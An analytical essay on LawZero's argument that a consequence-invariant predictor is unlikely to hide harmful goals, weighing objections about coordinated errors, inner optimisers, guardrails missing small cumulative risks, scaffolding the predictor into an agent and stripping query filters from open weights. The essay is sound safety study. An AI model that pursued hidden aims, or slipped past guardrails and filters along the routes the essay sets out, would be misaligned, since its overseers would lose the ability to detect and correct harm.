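In each band, the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell in every band. The average over all bands has the same limit, however training spreads predictors between them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band (R_shell = 10^−12), and that training can make the dangerous ones at most a million times more common (C_bad = 10^6). The bound is then 10^6 × 10^−12 = 10^−6. If training could make them a trillion times more common, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, but the bound is informative only if C_bad is well below 1/R_shell.

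LawZero says that the chance of a dangerous predictor is "extremely small" under stated conditions. The paper gives no estimate because nobody can directly calculate either quantity in practice, so the claim depends on the paper's arguments that both are small enough.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrates the argument for rarity with the board game Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01^100, or 10^−200, of playing well throughout. The paper has a similar example in which the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent,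 the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

Errors in a neural network are rarely independent, however. A predictor that misunderstood one idea, such as what counts as pressure on a vulnerable person, might misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors had the misunderstanding, the dangerous share would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example gives no reason to think that R_shell is tiny.

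The argument also has to hold at every level of loss, including the low levels that a well-trained predictor reaches. Random weights almost never produce a predictor that good, so researchers can't sample weights at random to estimate how many such predictors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Sampling a model's outputs for agentic skill has the same limitation.

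Another assumption is that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so it can miss small risks that add up. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of the harmful event by 0.01 and the effects add. The log-odds then rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that this doesn't happen in a given deployment.

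### A goal that training never asked for

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature that it favours for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this effect to grow roughly in proportion to the number of coordinated errors the harm requires. In the chatbot example, if training made each error 100 times more likely, C_bad would be 10^20,000, which would exactly cancel the rarity.

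The paper also gives a geometric argument that dangerous predictors are even rarer than this, because the harmful errors involve so few of the queries a predictor has to answer. The argument can fail if those errors lie in directions where a predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. The paper proposes checking whether anything visible during training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which models are dangerous, but it reports no such experiment.

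A well-known objection is that training for one purpose may produce an inner optimiser, a network that runs its own search for ways to reach a different goal. Such a network might predict accurately as long as accuracy served that goal. Its errors wouldn't be independent, since that goal would coordinate them.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. In either case, the predictor has to keep misjudging harm in a coordinated way, and such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss. If training ever reached zero loss, the predictor would match the posterior and make no such errors.

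This reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't answer most of the objection. The theorem already counts a predictor with an inner optimiser as dangerous if it would cause the harm. People worry that training might favour such predictors, perhaps because a network that can plan is better at predicting people who plan. If it did, C_bad would be large. The training loss might not prevent this. Suppose safety-related queries carry 1% of the weight in training and the predictor misjudges one in a million of them. Its errors then affect only a hundred-millionth of the training weight, so they barely change the loss unless they are extreme.

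Bengio and colleagues also rely on the predictor's explanations. A second component proposes readable statements that might explain an answer, and the predictor assigns each a probability. If the predictor's reasoning involved a hidden plan that it could put into words, the plan should appear in these statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might encode beliefs that it can't express as statements, so this only partly solves the problem of uncovering the knowledge in a model. Bengio adds that the meaning of the statements might drift from what people understand by them. He gives arguments against this but says he can't completely rule it out.

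### No hidden aims, but still useful to an agent

If all its assumptions hold, the theorem makes coordinated harm from the predictor itself unlikely. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The theorem therefore can't show that agentic capability is absent, and LawZero doesn't claim that it does.

Parts of the design are reasons to expect the capability. The predictor has to forecast the effects of actions, so a planning program could use it. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good predictor of this kind would in principle contain everything needed to predict the next word of a text, and they present this as evidence that the design loses none of a language model's predictive power. A scaffold could therefore recover an ordinary language model by asking the predictor how likely each possible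 next word is in something a person wrote, sampling one from those probabilities, and repeating. The resulting model would imitate people and their plans.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose stopping public users from asking how agents would behave, such as what an expert would do in the user's position. The answers to a series of such questions could guide someone through a long task. A filter on questions makes this harder for the public, but the predictor can still answer such questions, so anyone with the weights could remove the filter and ask.

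### Models trained on raw text

A base language model meets some of LawZero's conditions. Its developers train it on a fixed collection of text, and the objective doesn't reward it for what happens after someone reads its output. This is a fair reason to doubt that it has preferences about the effects of its answers, but a weaker one than LawZero's design would give, because the model learns to continue raw text as the writer would and may continue in the voice of a character who wants something. Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pre-trained language model, although they suggest that experiments on one could provide evidence for their approach.

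Training on web text may also involve some selection by consequences. The web now includes many outputs of earlier chatbots, which people often published because they found them useful or persuasive. A new model trained on this text would learn partly from answers that succeeded with readers. The effect is probably weaker than that of direct reward because the answers came from another model, but raw text has no reliable label that identifies them.

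The theorem does not cover models trained with reinforcement learning. When developers reward an assistant for answers that people approve of, or an agent for finishing a task, they reward it for the effects of its outputs. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor this way would bring back the selection pressure that their design tries to exclude. The theorem therefore offers no reassurance about today's assistants and agents, though this doesn't show that they have hidden goals.

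Some video predictors come closer to LawZero's conditions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from recorded video, and nothing evident in that training would have made it favor one outcome over another. It still became part of a system that controlled a robot arm.

### Which training records would an outsider need?

An outsider who wants to check the argument from data needs to be able to search the data from every stage of training, including any later fine-tuning. They also need the filter and samples of what it removed and what it let through. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they judged the result, so outsiders can do very little to check these claims.

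The argument from the objective requires records that show whether training started from random weights, what the objective and update rule were at each stage, and whether the model's outputs or users' reactions to them were fed back into its training. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence invariance is difficult to test or certify from black-box behaviour, so these records matter more than samples. They think it should be possible to write an objective that has this property by definition, which an outsider could then check by reading the code.

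The records should also explain how the developers chose which version to release. Suppose they train ten predictors on fixed data, try each on users and release the one that users liked best. They have selected a model for its effects on people, even though nothing in the training code rewards such effects. Bengio and colleagues' requirements rule out this kind of selection, but an outsider who saw only the code and data for the released version would miss it.

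Training records are useful only if they describe the model in question. An outsider could check this by repeating a short stretch of training between two saved versions of the model and seeing whether the result closely matches the later version. This would take much less computation than repeating the whole run, but it would leave the other stretches unchecked.

Developers can make a stronger case by combining the records with a fine-tuning test, because text that slipped past the filter may have taught the model more than the records suggest. If the model fails to show the skill after fine-tuning, that is much stronger evidence when the same fine-tuning brings out the skill in a similar model that has it. The natural comparison is a model trained on the same data without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained both at 6.9 billion parameters, but training a second model the size of today's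 largest ones would be extremely expensive.
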